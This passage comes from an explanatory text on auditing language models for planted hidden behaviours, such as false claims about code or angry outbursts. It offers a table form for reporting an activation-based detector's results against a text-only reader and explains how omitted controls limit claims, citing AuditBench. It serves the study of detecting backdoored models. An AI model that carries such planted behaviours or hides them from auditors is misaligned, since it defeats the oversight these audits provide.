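The result agrees with the search, but the correct answer is less certain than it is for a planted behaviour, because a failed search doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. False claims about code may also be easier to learn than angry outbursts. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

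### A short form for stating a result

A tester can state a result in a few lines. This form uses the constructed example and assumes that the tester ran all five controls and the sham did no better than chance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model measured | 100 versions of one model with a planted problem and 100 without; the method of planting; instrument on for every report |
| Held fixed | Prompts, sampling seeds, number of guesses, and an alarm threshold chosen before the test |
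| Controls run | Original model with the instrument off and on; planted change; reversed change; sham; strongest available text-only reader |
| Result | Instrument: 80% correct alarms, 5% false. Reader: 60% and 5% |
| Claim licensed | For problems of this kind, planted this way, the instrument detects 20 percentage points more than the reader at the same false-alarm rate |
| Claim not licensed | That it detects 80% of problems from ordinary training, or that an alarm is probably true |

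Leaving out a control narrows the claim a tester can make. Without the text-only reader, the tester can say that the reports were correct but not that they required access to the model's activations. If the tester didn't compare outputs with the instrument off and on, the claim covers only the instrumented model. Without unchanged models, the tester can't calculate a false-alarm rate. AuditBench's 58.0% therefore supports a claim about which tool best helps one agent find planted behaviours, but not about how far to trust an alarm.
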